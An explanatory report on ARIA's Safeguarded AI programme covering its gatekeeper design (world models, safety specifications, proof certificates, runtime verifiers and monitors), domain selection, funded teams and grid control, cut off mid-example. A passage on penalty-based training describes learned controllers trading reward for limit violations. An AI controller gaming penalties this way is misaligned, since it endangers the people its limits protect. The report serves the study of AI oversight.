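# Cyber-physical application demonstrations in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

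## What the programme set out to demonstrate

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding agency, launched the Safeguarded AI research programme in 2024 with a four-year budget of £59 million. The programme aimed to show that an AI system can run part of a real operation, such as a power grid or a clinical trial, with a mathematical proof that limits how likely it is to cause harm. ARIA wanted the same standard of assurance as in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to its launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

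Engineers call such operations cyber-physical systems because software and data control a physical or operational process. Mistakes in them are hard to reverse. Someone may catch a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, but by the time anyone notices a grid controller's bad decision, it has already changed the flow of current.

David Dalrymple, a software engineer and the programme's first director, set out the plan in his programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He wanted the programme to end with a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain. An AI tool would have to beat existing operations in that domain on both performance and robustness, and full deployment would have to be worth billions of pounds.

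### Three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer one objection. Technical Area 1, "Scaffolding", addressed the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. It was to build a language in which experts could describe how a system behaves and what counts as safe, along with software to store those descriptions and check proofs about them. Technical Area 2, "Machine Learning", was to adapt frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to help write the descriptions, search for proofs and train controllers. Sceptics doubted that a provably safe system could compete on cost and performance, and Dalrymple planned to answer them with a controller that outperformed uncertified ones in simulation. Technical Area 3, "Applications", was to take the results to people who run real-world systems.

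ARIA's funding calls give a rough picture of the budget. ARIA first offered £3.5 million for theory. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice to applicants, *Safeguarded AI*, listed £14.2 million for software infrastructure and user interfaces, and ARIA planned a single award of £18 million for machine learning. For applications, ARIA's August 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million in a first phase and a further £8.4 million in a second (a later page of the call gives £8.2 million). Applications would thus have received a little under a quarter of the £59 million.

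In Phase 1, ARIA was to pay about ten teams, some of them part-time, to learn what operators needed, collect data, and draft models and safety specifications by hand. The teams developing products would also prepare a curriculum of test problems, versions of one problem ranging from simple to realistic, which the whole programme would use as benchmarks. Other participants, potential users of the products, would supply information and feedback. In Phase 2, two to four full-time teams would use the new tools to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. Under either of ARIA's funding figures, each of these teams would receive roughly £2 million to £4 million.

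Dalrymple originally planned to open the applications call last. After feedback, he moved it forward so that users' needs could shape the tools. This meant that the Phase 1 teams started before there was a gatekeeper to try out, so their pilots could establish only whether a domain suited the method. Testing whether the method worked was left to Phase 2, which ARIA later cancelled.

The numbering has since changed. In late 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning area, as Dalrymple, then still director, explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA moved the £18 million earmarked for it to the first area, now called "Tooling". Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple, and her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), renumbered Applications as Technical Area 2. The applied work is therefore called TA3 in older documents and TA2 in newer ones.

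### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple calls the central idea a "gatekeeper", by which he means a whole workflow that ends in a decision to deploy an AI system or hold it back. Suppose a company wants an AI system to decide when a set of grid batteries should charge and discharge.

Work begins with the world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the batteries, the network and the demand for power can behave. AI assistants, which are fine-tuned copies of a frontier model, do much of the drafting. One interviews the experts, another reads scientific papers, others work from data, and each proposes changes to the shared world model. People audit every change, much as programmers review one another's code. The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. It includes a probability where there are grounds for one, as with the failure rate of a well-studied component.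 This is usually called Bayesian uncertainty. Where there are no such grounds, as perhaps with customers' response to a new tariff, it includes a range of possibilities without specifying which are likelier. This is usually called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

The next component is the safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. Engineering knowledge alone cannot settle this. For example, a town's residents should decide how much risk of a blackout to accept. Dalrymple wanted such decisions made through collective deliberation, with AI helping to turn the conclusions into numbers.

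Controller training starts only after that. Another copy of the frontier model goes through reinforcement learning, improving by trial and reward, and the training favours controllers that perform well and are easy to verify. If the verification software finds conditions under which the controller breaks the specification, those conditions can be added to the training data.

A further AI system now searches for a proof certificate, a mathematical object that a simple program can check. The idea rests on a familiar asymmetry. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, while anyone can multiply proposed factors together and see whether they give the number. Among the kinds of certificate that Dalrymple lists are some built on supermartingales, quantities that do not grow on average. In the simplest version, the certificate assigns a number, never negative, to each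 state of the system, and three conditions must hold:

- the number is at least 1 in every unsafe state;
- it is at most some small $p$ in every permitted starting state;
- with the controller in charge, its expected value never rises from one moment to the next, however the open possibilities in the world model turn out.

A quantity that starts at $p$ or below and does not grow on average has a probability of at most $p$ of ever reaching 1, so the system has a probability of at most $p$ of ever reaching an unsafe state. Finding such a function for a neural network may take a lot of computation, but whether a proposed function meets the three conditions has a definite answer.

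The certificate goes to the proof checker, a program small enough for people to verify formally. If the checker accepts the certificate, the company may deploy the controller. If not, the controller stays out of service and the search or training resumes.

Dalrymple also wanted safeguards in addition to the proof. He described a fast verifier that runs alongside the controller. Before each action, the verifier must confirm that a backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If it cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. Monitoring software would also compare incoming data with the world model and raise an alarm when the two diverge.

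The design is attractive because its most capable components need the least trust. Dalrymple allowed the controller and the proof search to be "potentially strongly superhuman" black boxes, since a wrong proof would fail the check, but he limited the AI systems that help write models and specifications to roughly human level. People must still trust the checker, the world model and the specification. Ammann likewise argued in 2026 that as machines take over more of the proving, the specifications and assumptions become what people must audit most carefully.

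### The guarantee in symbols

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis condenses the whole requirement into one line. Lightly rewritten, it is

$$\forall C \in I:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{the trajectory of the AI system in } C \text{ is unsafe}\big] \le p\%$$

Here $C$ is one set of initial conditions in which the system might find itself, and $I$ is the family of all plausible sets, which may be infinite. A trajectory is the path that the system and its surroundings then follow over time. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ of a yes-or-no event is its probability, so the formula means that for every $C$ in $I$, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most $p$ per cent. Because the symbol $\forall$ ("for every") applies the limit to each set of conditions separately, good results in one cannot make up for bad results in another.

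The line leaves open what "unsafe" means, and the thesis supplies an example specification to fill the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\;\; \mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \mathrm{AIController})(\omega)\big)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v)\big(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \mathrm{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

The requirement compares two runs of the world model that share the same $\omega$, a random draw that settles everything uncertain. The first run has the AI controller in the control slot $S$, and the second has a controller that does nothing. A draw is bad if at least one person $v$ comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. The probability of a bad draw must be below 1 in 10,000.

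The comparison isolates the harm that the controller causes, so it excludes anyone whom a storm would have injured anyway. Injuring one person still counts as harm even if the controller rescues a hundred others. However, the formula records only whether there is a victim, so one injury and a thousand count the same.

In practice, two choices in the example would need care: the period a run covers and the do-nothing comparison. If a run covered a single day and the days were independent, a daily limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit a yearly probability of about 3.6%. On a power grid, doing nothing might itself black out a city, so a reckless controller could pass if everyone it harmed would have been harmed in the blackout anyway. A grid operator would presumably want to compare against today's control method instead. Dalrymple offered the formula as an illustration, and Ammann still mentions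 the do-nothing comparison as one possible form of specification.

The word "guarantee" is also somewhat loose. In a revision of the thesis later in 2024, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) allowed a weaker kind of assurance alongside proved bounds, because it was uncertain whether AI could find the proofs. The weaker kind is an estimate of the probability of harm that is sure to become correct only in the limit, as the amount of computation grows. With any finite amount, the estimate can be wrong by an unknown margin, so an operator would need to know which kind of assurance was being offered.

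### Why testing was not enough

Developers of frontier models mostly rely on two checks before release. In evaluations, they ask the model a fixed set of questions and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple objected that both are informative mainly when they find a problem, because a clean result doesn't show what the model would do with inputs that nobody tried.

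If the battery controller completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A controller with failure rate $q$ would have a $(1-q)^{3000}$ chance of such a record, and that chance drops to 5% when $q$ is about 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 clean runs, which is demanding but often feasible in a simulator.

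The 0.1% is an average over the mixture of conditions from which the tester drew the runs, so it can be low even if the controller always fails under one of them. Suppose a cold week without wind makes up 1 in 10,000 of that mixture and the controller fails every time it occurs. The 3,000 runs will miss that week about 74% of the time. The controller fails in only 0.01% of cases overall, but it violates Dalrymple's guarantee because the probability of an unsafe trajectory is 100% under one condition in $I$. If the mixture contains no such week, no number of runs drawn from it will reveal the fault.

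*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which defines the wider family of methods that includes the gatekeeper, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, provided that driving conditions stay the same. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate may then no longer hold.

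A proof depends on the world model instead of on sampling. If the modellers forgot the windless week, the proof will still go through, and the controller will fail when that week arrives. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include in their definition that the world model must cover every effect relevant to the specification and should, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. However, adding conditions to $I$ makes the proof harder, and a controller that must be safe in all of them may have to run the batteries so cautiously that it earns little.

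The case for proof over testing is strongest where people understand a system well enough to write down what can happen to it. ARIA therefore asked for domains that were difficult because they had many interacting parts, not because the science was unsolved. For the same reason, a successful proof on paper would not have answered the applied strand's main question.

### The claim that the applied strand had to refute

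In the thesis, Dalrymple imagines a sceptic who says that even if AI systems could provably meet their specifications, "no one would really use them", because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. He built the applied strand around this worry. To refute it, he wanted an organisation to maintain an actual production deployment.

ARIA worded the claim differently in the call of August 2024, where it set out to challenge the view that "guaranteed safe AI will provide no additional economic value beyond mainstream AI". Different evidence would refute each version. A careful trial could show added value even if no operator adopted the tool, for instance if the tool cut costs compared with the baseline (the method in use today) and mainstream AI could not match the saving at acceptable risk. But a grid company can agree that a tool saves money and still decline it, because its regulator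 has no procedure for accepting a proof certificate or because nobody has settled who pays if the world model is wrong.

Both wordings go beyond safety and compare guaranteed AI with mainstream AI, so beating an old scheduling program would not be enough if an ordinary machine-learning system did equally well and the operator was willing to trust it. The applied strand needed cases where operators were not using AI because they could not rely on it, and where a guarantee would change their minds. Dalrymple also had a game-theoretic reason to care about profit: rival AI developers would agree to a slower, safer route only if it made money along the way.

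Balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion over 2022/3, according to ARIA. A saving of 1% would be £70 million a year, more than the programme's entire budget, but this is not evidence that a gatekeeper could achieve any saving.

The thesis had made operational use the test of the applied strand, but within months ARIA's August call described it as a "stretch goal". ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator in a relevant domain would be using a Safeguarded AI system in its daily work, in a setting where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds.

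## How the domains and teams were chosen

ARIA wanted a system in daily use by 2028, so it needed problems for which a team could demonstrate a solution within the programme's four years. In its August 2024 call, ARIA listed seven criteria for suitable domains and twenty areas it was exploring, from power grids to personalised teaching. ARIA planned to choose the domains after reading the proposals, so applicants still had to argue that their problem qualified.

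### Seven criteria for a domain

ARIA's first criterion was scalability. It wanted each domain to offer many versions of one problem, from small to large, because the whole programme was to use them as benchmarks. If a modeller describes each grid battery by one of ten charge levels, five batteries have 100,000 joint states and twenty have $10^{20}$, too many to check one by one. A team that starts with one battery and keeps adding more can find the size at which a method of proof stops working, then test whether a cleverer method can handle more batteries. This isn't possible with a one-off problem, such as choosing a site for a country's only nuclear waste store, because it has no series of smaller versions.

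ARIA also required that a domain's main difficulty not be an unsolved scientific problem. It named two warning signs: experts lack even an informal consensus about substantial parts of the predictive model, or nobody can measure the phenomenon in enough detail. It preferred domains that were hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts" and would accept, with less enthusiasm, problems that take too long to compute. The requirement follows from the gatekeeper's design, in which a proof holds only relative to a world model. Experts who disagree about the model will also disagree about whether the proof means anything. An AI system that chooses treatments for a disease whose cause is disputed would not meet the requirement.

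Chaotic systems can be unpredictable even when their laws are well understood, because small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, it is about a thousand times larger after twenty days, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a week. Beyond a certain horizon, a world model that represents this uncertainty accurately can rule out very little, and the only controller that can be proved safe may be one that hardly does anything. ARIA therefore asked for domains where this sensitivity does not overwhelm prediction. Randomness alone is no obstacle, because the gatekeeper works with probabilities. For example, an engineer with records of thousands of transformers can estimate the risk of failure well without knowing when a particular one will fail.

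Next, ARIA looked for safety-critical or mission-critical work that needed high trust, where unreliability was keeping AI out and a guarantee would directly address that problem. Film recommendations don't qualify, since a bad suggestion does little harm and companies have used machine learning for them for years. Domains where AI has stalled for other reasons, such as missing data or high cost, don't qualify either, because a proof certificate would not help. Of the criteria, this one is the strongest response to doubts that guaranteed AI adds anything to mainstream AI.

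Applicants could meet the bias criterion by having data free of systemic bias, by having no reason to expect language models trained on internet text to introduce any, or by presenting a plan for keeping bias out of the model. Since a plan was enough, the criterion probably screened out careless proposals more than whole domains. It matters because a proof does not protect against bias in the world model. For example, a hospital's records might understate how ill one group of patients is, perhaps because those patients see a doctor less often. A triage system could satisfy every specification in a world model built from those records and still send those patients home too early.

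ARIA also wanted successful deployment to be worth billions of pounds, which excludes niche problems however well they suit the method. A sector's total spending is a poor guide to this value. The UK spends £1.5 billion a year maintaining 100,000 bridges and other structures on its roads and railways, according to *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure*, a page by Mind Foundry, an AI company that later joined the programme. A tool that cut this bill by a tenth would save £150 million a year, so it would take almost seven years to save £1 billion, although fewer closures and collapses might add a good deal to the savings.

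The last requirement was that operators already had some way of handling large cases, even an approximate or expensive one, to serve as a baseline against which a team could measure its new model or controller. This ruled out tasks that nobody performs yet, such as directing thousands of flying taxis over a city. Together with the need for trust, it narrowed ARIA's search to work that is worth billions, that people already do well enough to measure, and that they are still unwilling to hand to AI.

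### Four domains that fit

Power grids meet the criteria most easily. ARIA's examples included matching supply and demand in real time, forecasting demand, updating network models as households add solar panels, and stabilising the grid's phase (keeping generators across the network oscillating in step). Engineers know the physics of circuits, a test problem can be scaled up from one street to a whole country, and control rooms already do the job, which provides a baseline. The weak point is that wind and solar power depend on the weather, but dispatchers mostly need forecasts for the next few hours, and those are fairly good.

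The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives an example of how a lack of trust can limit adoption. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains many devices, such as car chargers and heat pumps, to make local decisions that work well together. According to the university, the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators, and the companies that pool small devices and sell their flexibility, from adopting it. The university leads a project to remove this obstacle, so it has an interest in this explanation.

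For mobile networks, ARIA suggested allocating radio capacity from moment to moment so that transmitters use less energy. Many modern masts use beamforming, in which a group of small antennas together points a signal at a phone, and software assigns channels to phones. ARIA also listed long-term planning of new capacity and the management of backhaul, the links that carry traffic between the masts and the core of the network. Radio waves are well understood, a test problem can start with one mast, and today's allocation software is an obvious baseline.

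High trust is less necessary in mobile networks than on a grid. Emergency calls aside, a bad decision usually means a slow connection or a dropped call, which is a serious commercial problem but rarely puts anyone in danger. A network company might reasonably accept an ordinary machine-learning controller after a careful trial, and a proof would then add little. A team in this domain would have to show that operators are avoiding such controllers because they lack a guarantee, and not just because their present software is good enough.

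Supply chains involve many tasks, and ARIA listed demand forecasting, working out how much stock each warehouse will need, and routing the last leg of deliveries. A van can visit ten stops in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty stops in more than $2 \times 10^{18}$. Planners have dealt with this problem for decades and use software that finds good routes without proving they are the best, which also provides a baseline for comparison.

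Customer orders and port closures are hard to model because no law of physics governs them. People who agree about how goods move through a warehouse can still disagree about the odds of a strike, so the world model would need a range of possibilities for such events instead of a single probability. A plan that must be safe across a wide range tends to require a lot of expensive stock. ARIA listed vaccines and other medicines as a separate area and wanted specifications there to reflect public health instead of profit. The need for high trust is also greater for medicines, because a late delivery can kill a patient, while a late parcel mostly just loses money.

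The clinical example in the call was "dynamic optimisation of clinical trials", which presumably means changing a trial while it runs, for instance by assigning more patients to the dose that is doing better. A trial can pass the test of settled science even though nobody yet knows whether the drug works, because the world model can include both possibilities. The specification can then limit the probability that the trial declares a useless drug effective, and separately the probability that patients come to harm. Statisticians have long known how to calculate such error rates. A modeller can start with two groups and one dose, add complications later, and use trials with a fixed design as the baseline.

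Bias is the harder criterion for trials. A system that learns from past trials with few older patients may plan badly for that group, so an applicant would need a way to correct for this. Lindus Health (2025), which runs trials for drug developers and later won funding from the programme, warned that biased decisions and hallucinations (plausible but false output) could spoil a trial's design. It also said clinical researchers were reluctant to adopt AI tools, the sort of barrier ARIA wanted to find.

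### Weather and epidemics

ARIA's list also included climate and weather prediction, and epidemiology. ARIA's procurement notice for the call named only five example areas, including these two, but neither fits the criteria well.

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system. It does well on most of the other points, because the physics of the atmosphere is largely known, good forecasts are very valuable, and national weather services publish predictions that anyone can score the next day. But nobody can say whether it will rain on a given street three weeks from now, and no method of proof will change that. An applicant could avoid the problem by forecasting only a few days ahead, or by working on climate and predicting how often heatwaves will occur over several decades rather than whether one will arrive on a particular day.

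ARIA was especially interested in predictions under different interventions, but there is little to use as a baseline for these. If a government wants to know how a new policy would affect the climate, there is no record of that policy's past effects to compare with the model's prediction. It is also less obvious what a guarantee would cover, because a forecast can cause harm only when someone acts on it. The specification would have to concern either the forecast's reliability (floods should follow on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of flooding) or a decision that depends on the forecast, such as when to open a reservoir's gates.

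Epidemics are hard to fit to the criteria on settled science and predictability. Early in an outbreak, the number of new cases multiplies in each generation of infection by roughly the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each case infects. Over ten generations, 100 new cases become about 620 if that number is 1.2 and about 2,900 if it is 1.4, and early data may not be good enough to tell the two values apart. This is uncertainty about a parameter rather than sensitivity to initial conditions, but it makes the forecast unreliable in a similar way. Experts also have no agreed model of how people change their behaviour when they hear about an outbreak, or of how they may change it again when they hear the forecast.

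Better measurement would help, and ARIA's examples included combining many sources of data, including metagenomics (sequencing all the genetic material in a sample such as sewage). A gatekeeper could also include the whole range from 1.2 to 1.4 in its world model and still prove something useful, such as that a plan provides enough hospital beds at the upper end. The proof would still be sound if the true value turned out to be 1.2, but hospitals would have prepared for nearly five times as many patients as they got. The proof can't determine whether that is acceptable, because that depends on how much a bed costs and how much harm a shortage would cause.

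An applicant could have proposed work in either domain, but would have had to choose a part of it that fit the criteria. ARIA said that suitable areas were "likely" to meet all seven, which gave its reviewers some discretion.

### Why ARIA left out verified software

The list left out one of the easiest domains, verified software, which ARIA considered highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper. Verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. For a program that sorts a list of names, the specification is that the output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. The rules of the programming language fix what each instruction does, so the modeller doesn't have to describe the weather or predict what customers will do. ARIA described the world model as implicit in the logic of the specification. People still have to check that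 the specification is right and that the compiler and hardware work correctly, but they don't have to build and defend a model of a port or a hospital first.

ARIA left out verified software because the agency's mission is to "change the perception of what's possible or valuable". ARIA thought AI researchers already accepted that verified software was possible and valuable, so another demonstration would change few minds. This is a fair argument for a funder that wants to persuade sceptics, but it meant giving up the domain in which a team was most likely to complete the whole workflow early. The remaining teams would have to convince people that their world models were right before any proof based on them could be persuasive.

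ARIA applied the boundary loosely in the other direction. Its twenty areas included research planning, risk assessment and personalised courses of study, which involve very little machinery. They also included data integration where people do it by hand to avoid mistakes, as in healthcare. For these tasks, as for a power grid, someone has to describe a messy part of the world before proving anything about it.

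ARIA still invited specialists in verified software to write in about cyber-physical problems just beyond the reach of their current techniques, and it planned a separate funding call open to their field. Since the programme's change of direction, ARIA has focused its applied funding on security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

### Recruiting users before the tools existed

The applications call was the programme's second, after a call for mathematical theory that closed in May 2024. ARIA had not yet opened its calls for machine learning, the user interface, or the software that would store models and check proofs. ARIA said it started the applications work early to reduce the risk that these tools would prove impractical for their users.

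A theorist who designs a modelling language without users may well produce one that handles textbook examples elegantly but doesn't work for a drug factory. If a team reports early on that its operators need to describe delays, missing data and staff who override the computer, the designers can allow for that before they fix the language. Besides asking for feedback, ARIA promised that the programme's AI systems would be tailored to the applied teams' test problems. The choice of domains would therefore help determine what the tools were good at, and too narrow a range could have limited their usefulness elsewhere.

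ARIA wanted to assess whether each domain suited the capabilities emerging elsewhere in the programme, but the early start made this awkward. In late 2024, ARIA was still asking for expressions of interest from people who might set up the machine-learning organisation, so teams had to judge the fit against a published plan rather than anything they could run.

### How ARIA picked the teams

ARIA invited applications on two tracks. Track 1 was for product developers, who would build tools for customers in a particular sector. Individuals, start-ups, large companies and non-profit research organisations could apply, as could an operator, such as a grid company, that wanted to set up its own small development team. Track 2 was for end users who wanted to help shape a product without building it. They would take part in interviews and other customer research run by a Track 1 team in the same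 sector, so a Track 2 applicant was of little use unless ARIA also funded a suitable developer.

A developer needs to know how an operator runs its system today, how often things go wrong and what that costs, but few companies want to publish this. During contract negotiations, the Programme Director was to agree with each team what it could comfortably share. ARIA would record this as "specification information", which nobody could share outside the programme without the owner's permission. The teams kept the intellectual property in their models and controllers. ARIA asked only for a non-exclusive, non-commercial licence to use their data in the programme's other research.

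The call opened on 7 August 2024, and applicants had eight weeks, until noon on 2 October, to submit a proposal of at most four pages. A proposal had to explain the project and the technical approach, introduce the team and why it wanted to do the work, and answer administrative questions on topics such as budget and conflicts of interest. ARIA first screened the proposals for format and scope, and checked applicants' identities and any national security risks. Reviewers with a conflict of interest had to stand aside.

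The Programme Director and technical experts from inside and outside ARIA then assessed each remaining proposal on six criteria:

- **Worth shooting for:** the project could be transformative and adds something unique to the programme's mix of approaches.
- **Differentiated:** nobody else is already funding or developing the same approach.
- **Well defined:** the tasks, costs, timetable and team are clear and realistic.
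- **Responsible:** the applicants have identified the main ethical, legal and regulatory risks and have a feasible plan for them.
- **Intrinsic motivation:** the team knows the problem deeply, brings together people from different disciplines and wants to work on it.
- **Benefit to the UK:** most of the spending takes place in the UK, or the project offers the country some comparable benefit.

ARIA expected proposals to "spike", meaning to be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. Dalrymple, as Programme Director, made the final selection and had to justify it internally. He considered the balance of the whole portfolio, its fit with the programme's goals and the diversity of the applicants, so a high score did not guarantee funding. A strong grid proposal could lose to a weaker one in a domain that nobody else had covered. This makes sense if the aim is to find out which domains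 suit the method, since ARIA would learn mostly the same thing from three similar grid projects. The approach also gives one person a lot of discretion, and an applicant who lost would have found it hard to tell whether the proposal was poor or merely similar to another.

ARIA's later summary of the call does not give the number of applicants or the reasons for rejections, so readers cannot tell from it how strictly the reviewers applied the seven domain criteria.

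### Money, timetable and deliverables

The £5.4 million for Phase 1, including VAT where it applied, provided an average of £540,000 for each of the ten teams to run pilots of 12 to 15 months. ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on 18 November 2024, with work starting before the end of the year and finishing by the end of March 2026. It would decide on Phase 2 in early 2026. The pilot teams would have to submit new proposals for Phase 2, and newcomers could compete with them for the two to four places.

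Work started later than planned. Oxford's grid project began on 27 February 2025 and was due to end on 26 May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page. This gave it the full 15 months but put its end date about eight weeks after the original limit. If ARIA had kept to its timetable for Phase 2, it would have had to judge the project before the work was complete.

By the end of Phase 1, each product team was to have produced:

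- a curriculum of test problems, with models and safety specifications;
- a list of requirements, both functional (what the product must do) and non-functional (how fast or how reliably it must do it);
- relevant datasets or simulators;
- evaluation suites, which are sets of tests for predictive models and controllers;
- a map of the people and organisations with a stake in the product, and a plausible path to deployment.

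End users did not have to produce any of this. They were to comment on the developers' work and supply the facts about current operations needed for a baseline. ARIA would meet each team once a quarter to discuss progress and put the team in touch with the people building the tools.

The teams had to write their models and specifications by hand or find existing ones, because the AI assistants that were to do much of the drafting in Phase 2 did not exist yet. This work is slow, which limits how large a model a small team can finish in 15 months. But if a team has written a careful model of a small supply chain without AI help, people could later check an AI system's draft against it instead of relying only on their own judgement.

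The list does not include a working controller, so a team could complete Phase 1 by showing in detail what a safe controller would have to do, on which data and for whom, without training one.

### The funded projects

ARIA funded nine teams, as the University of Oxford and Mind Foundry both reported. If it spent the whole £5.4 million on them, the average award was £600,000. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) puts the grant for its project at £460,000, about three-quarters of that average. The table lists six of the nine teams. The lead organisation or ARIA confirms each project's place in the programme. For example, HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* confirms it for the start-up's work on logistics.

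| Project | Lead organisation | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| SAGEflex: Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid-Edge Flexibility | University of Oxford | Electricity grids: coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries |
| BPAI: Towards Large-Scale Validation of Business Process Artificial Intelligence | University of Oxford | Business processes |
| SAFER-ADS: Towards Safety Assurance of Frontier AI for Automated Driving Systems | University of York | Automated driving |
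| Digital Custodians | Mind Foundry, with the engineering firm WSP | Maintenance of bridges and other ageing structures |
| Transforming clinical trial design using safe and reliable AI | Lindus Health, with the University of Oxford | Clinical trials |
| SAILS: Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management | HASH | Pharmaceutical supply chains |

Two of these projects, on the maintenance of old bridges and on automated driving, fall outside the twenty areas that ARIA had listed, although ARIA did mention robots in human environments. ARIA had said it would apply the list loosely, and the reviewers evidently did. None of the six projects is about weather or epidemics.

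Automated driving is perhaps the boldest choice under the criteria. The difficulty lies in a car's surroundings rather than its mechanics, which are fairly simple. Simon Burton, who leads the York project, spoke of "complex AI systems operating in ambiguous real-world scenarios", and it is hard to specify formally what a pedestrian in the rain looks like to a camera. That is closer to an unsolved problem than to a problem with many interacting parts. But the need for trust is very clear, and York planned to work in simulation, where mistakes can't injure anyone.

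Universities lead three of the six projects and companies lead the other three. No grid operator, road authority or drug manufacturer leads any of them. Lindus Health comes closest to an operator, since it runs clinical trials itself. Mind Foundry brought in some of the missing experience through its steering committee, which includes engineers from Leeds City Council and Network Rail, the owner of most of Britain's railway infrastructure. The lack of operators leading projects matters a good deal for the stretch goal of daily use, because developers can ask operators what they need, but only operators can decide to switch a system on.

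The project teams also overlap somewhat with the theory side of the programme. ARIA's list of theory teams includes Nobuko Yoshida of Oxford and Radu Calinescu of York. Yoshida co-leads the business-process project, her research group is Lindus Health's partner, and Calinescu is on the automated driving team. At least half of the six projects therefore involve people who were also helping to design the mathematics. This overlap gets users' needs to the theorists quickly, which was the reason for opening the call early, but it also means that some of the people whose work would show whether a domain suited the tools had a stake in those tools.

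## Electricity grids: coordinating many small devices and supporting operators

At least two of ARIA's applied teams worked on electricity. The SAGEflex team at Oxford studied controllers that run batteries, heat pumps and car chargers without waiting for instructions from a control room. The SAINTES team at Exeter studied software that advises the people who run energy systems. The Oxford team has published much more than the Exeter team, including a method that trains 1,000 controllers to share one local network.

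### Why central dispatch struggles

Grid operators traditionally balance supply and demand by central dispatch, in which a control room works out how much each power station should generate and sends out instructions. This suits a system with a limited number of large stations. Saltmarsh, chief technology officer of the Energy Systems Catapult, writes in *Flexibility at scale* that the future system will instead rely on millions of small assets, such as electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, that respond to control signals.

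Suppose a control room had to schedule a million such devices every 15 minutes. It would make 96 million decisions a day, and these would depend on one another, because energy that a battery supplies at noon isn't available at six. Tomorrow's weather and demand for car charging are uncertain, so the plan should account for many possible days. Considering 100 of them may require calculating close to ten billion quantities. The equations that relate power to voltage in an alternating-current (AC) network are also nonlinear, so a solver may not find the cheapest plan even if it has time to finish.

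The central plan depends on messages from the devices, and some of these will arrive late or not at all. A modern telecoms network can carry the volume, which would be about 1,100 messages a second for a million devices reporting every 15 minutes. Households may also object to a company tracking when they charge their cars and heat their rooms.

Engineers have tried two ways of splitting up the calculation. In distributed optimisation, devices or districts each solve a small part and exchange messages until their answers agree. In aggregation, a company bundles its customers' devices, tells the operator what range of power the bundle can deliver, and then divides the operator's instruction among them. Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) argue in *GradMAP* that distributed optimisation often needs too many messages and converges slowly. They add that aggregation depends on describing the bundle's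 range accurately, which is hard when the weather, the devices and the network all affect it.

### Training the controllers together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device has its own controller, called an agent, and all the agents train together, usually in a simulator. Training can use data from the whole network. Afterwards, each agent makes decisions from local information, such as the time, the price and the charge in its battery. The most demanding computation happens during training, so a home battery needs only a small program to use the result.

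The agents can coordinate without exchanging messages because they learn complementary behaviours. If every battery on a simulated street discharges at six o'clock, the voltage rises too far and the agents' scores fall. Over many simulated days, some agents may learn to discharge earlier and others to wait when the local voltage is high.

Operators have good reason to distrust habits that agents learn this way. The simplest method of teaching a limit is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it breaks the limit. Suppose an agent earns £1 a day by exporting power and loses £500 each time it breaks a voltage limit. Over 1,000 days, a policy that exports daily and breaks the limit once still earns about £500 more than a policy that never exports, so training will steer the agent towards it. A larger penalty makes violations less rewarding but does not rule them out.

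A lower average violation rate can also come with a larger maximum deviation. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) compares several learned controllers on a simulated network. One that learned from rewards alone let the voltage deviate from its nominal value by up to 5.76%, which was outside the limits. Building the voltage limits into the training reduced the violation rate to about 0.41%, but the largest deviation grew to 6.05%. A controller that also learned from human corrections during training had no violations when tested without human correction.

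Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, find a similar weakness in earlier research on safe multi-agent learning. Some of those methods satisfy the limits only in expectation, so they can still overload a transformer in a particular hour even if its average load is within the limit.

### Six homes on one line

A small invented example shows why testing each controller separately isn't enough. Six homes share a line with a resistance of 0.2 ohms, and the substation at the other end holds its voltage at 230 V. Each home has a battery that can export 5 kW. The voltage at the homes must not exceed 253 V, which is 10% above nominal.

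At 230 V, 5 kW corresponds to a current of about 21.7 amperes. Pushing that current through 0.2 ohms raises the voltage at the homes by about 4.3 V. If $n$ homes export at once, the voltage is roughly

$$V \approx 230 + n \times \frac{5000}{230}\times 0.2 \approx 230 + 4.35\,n$$

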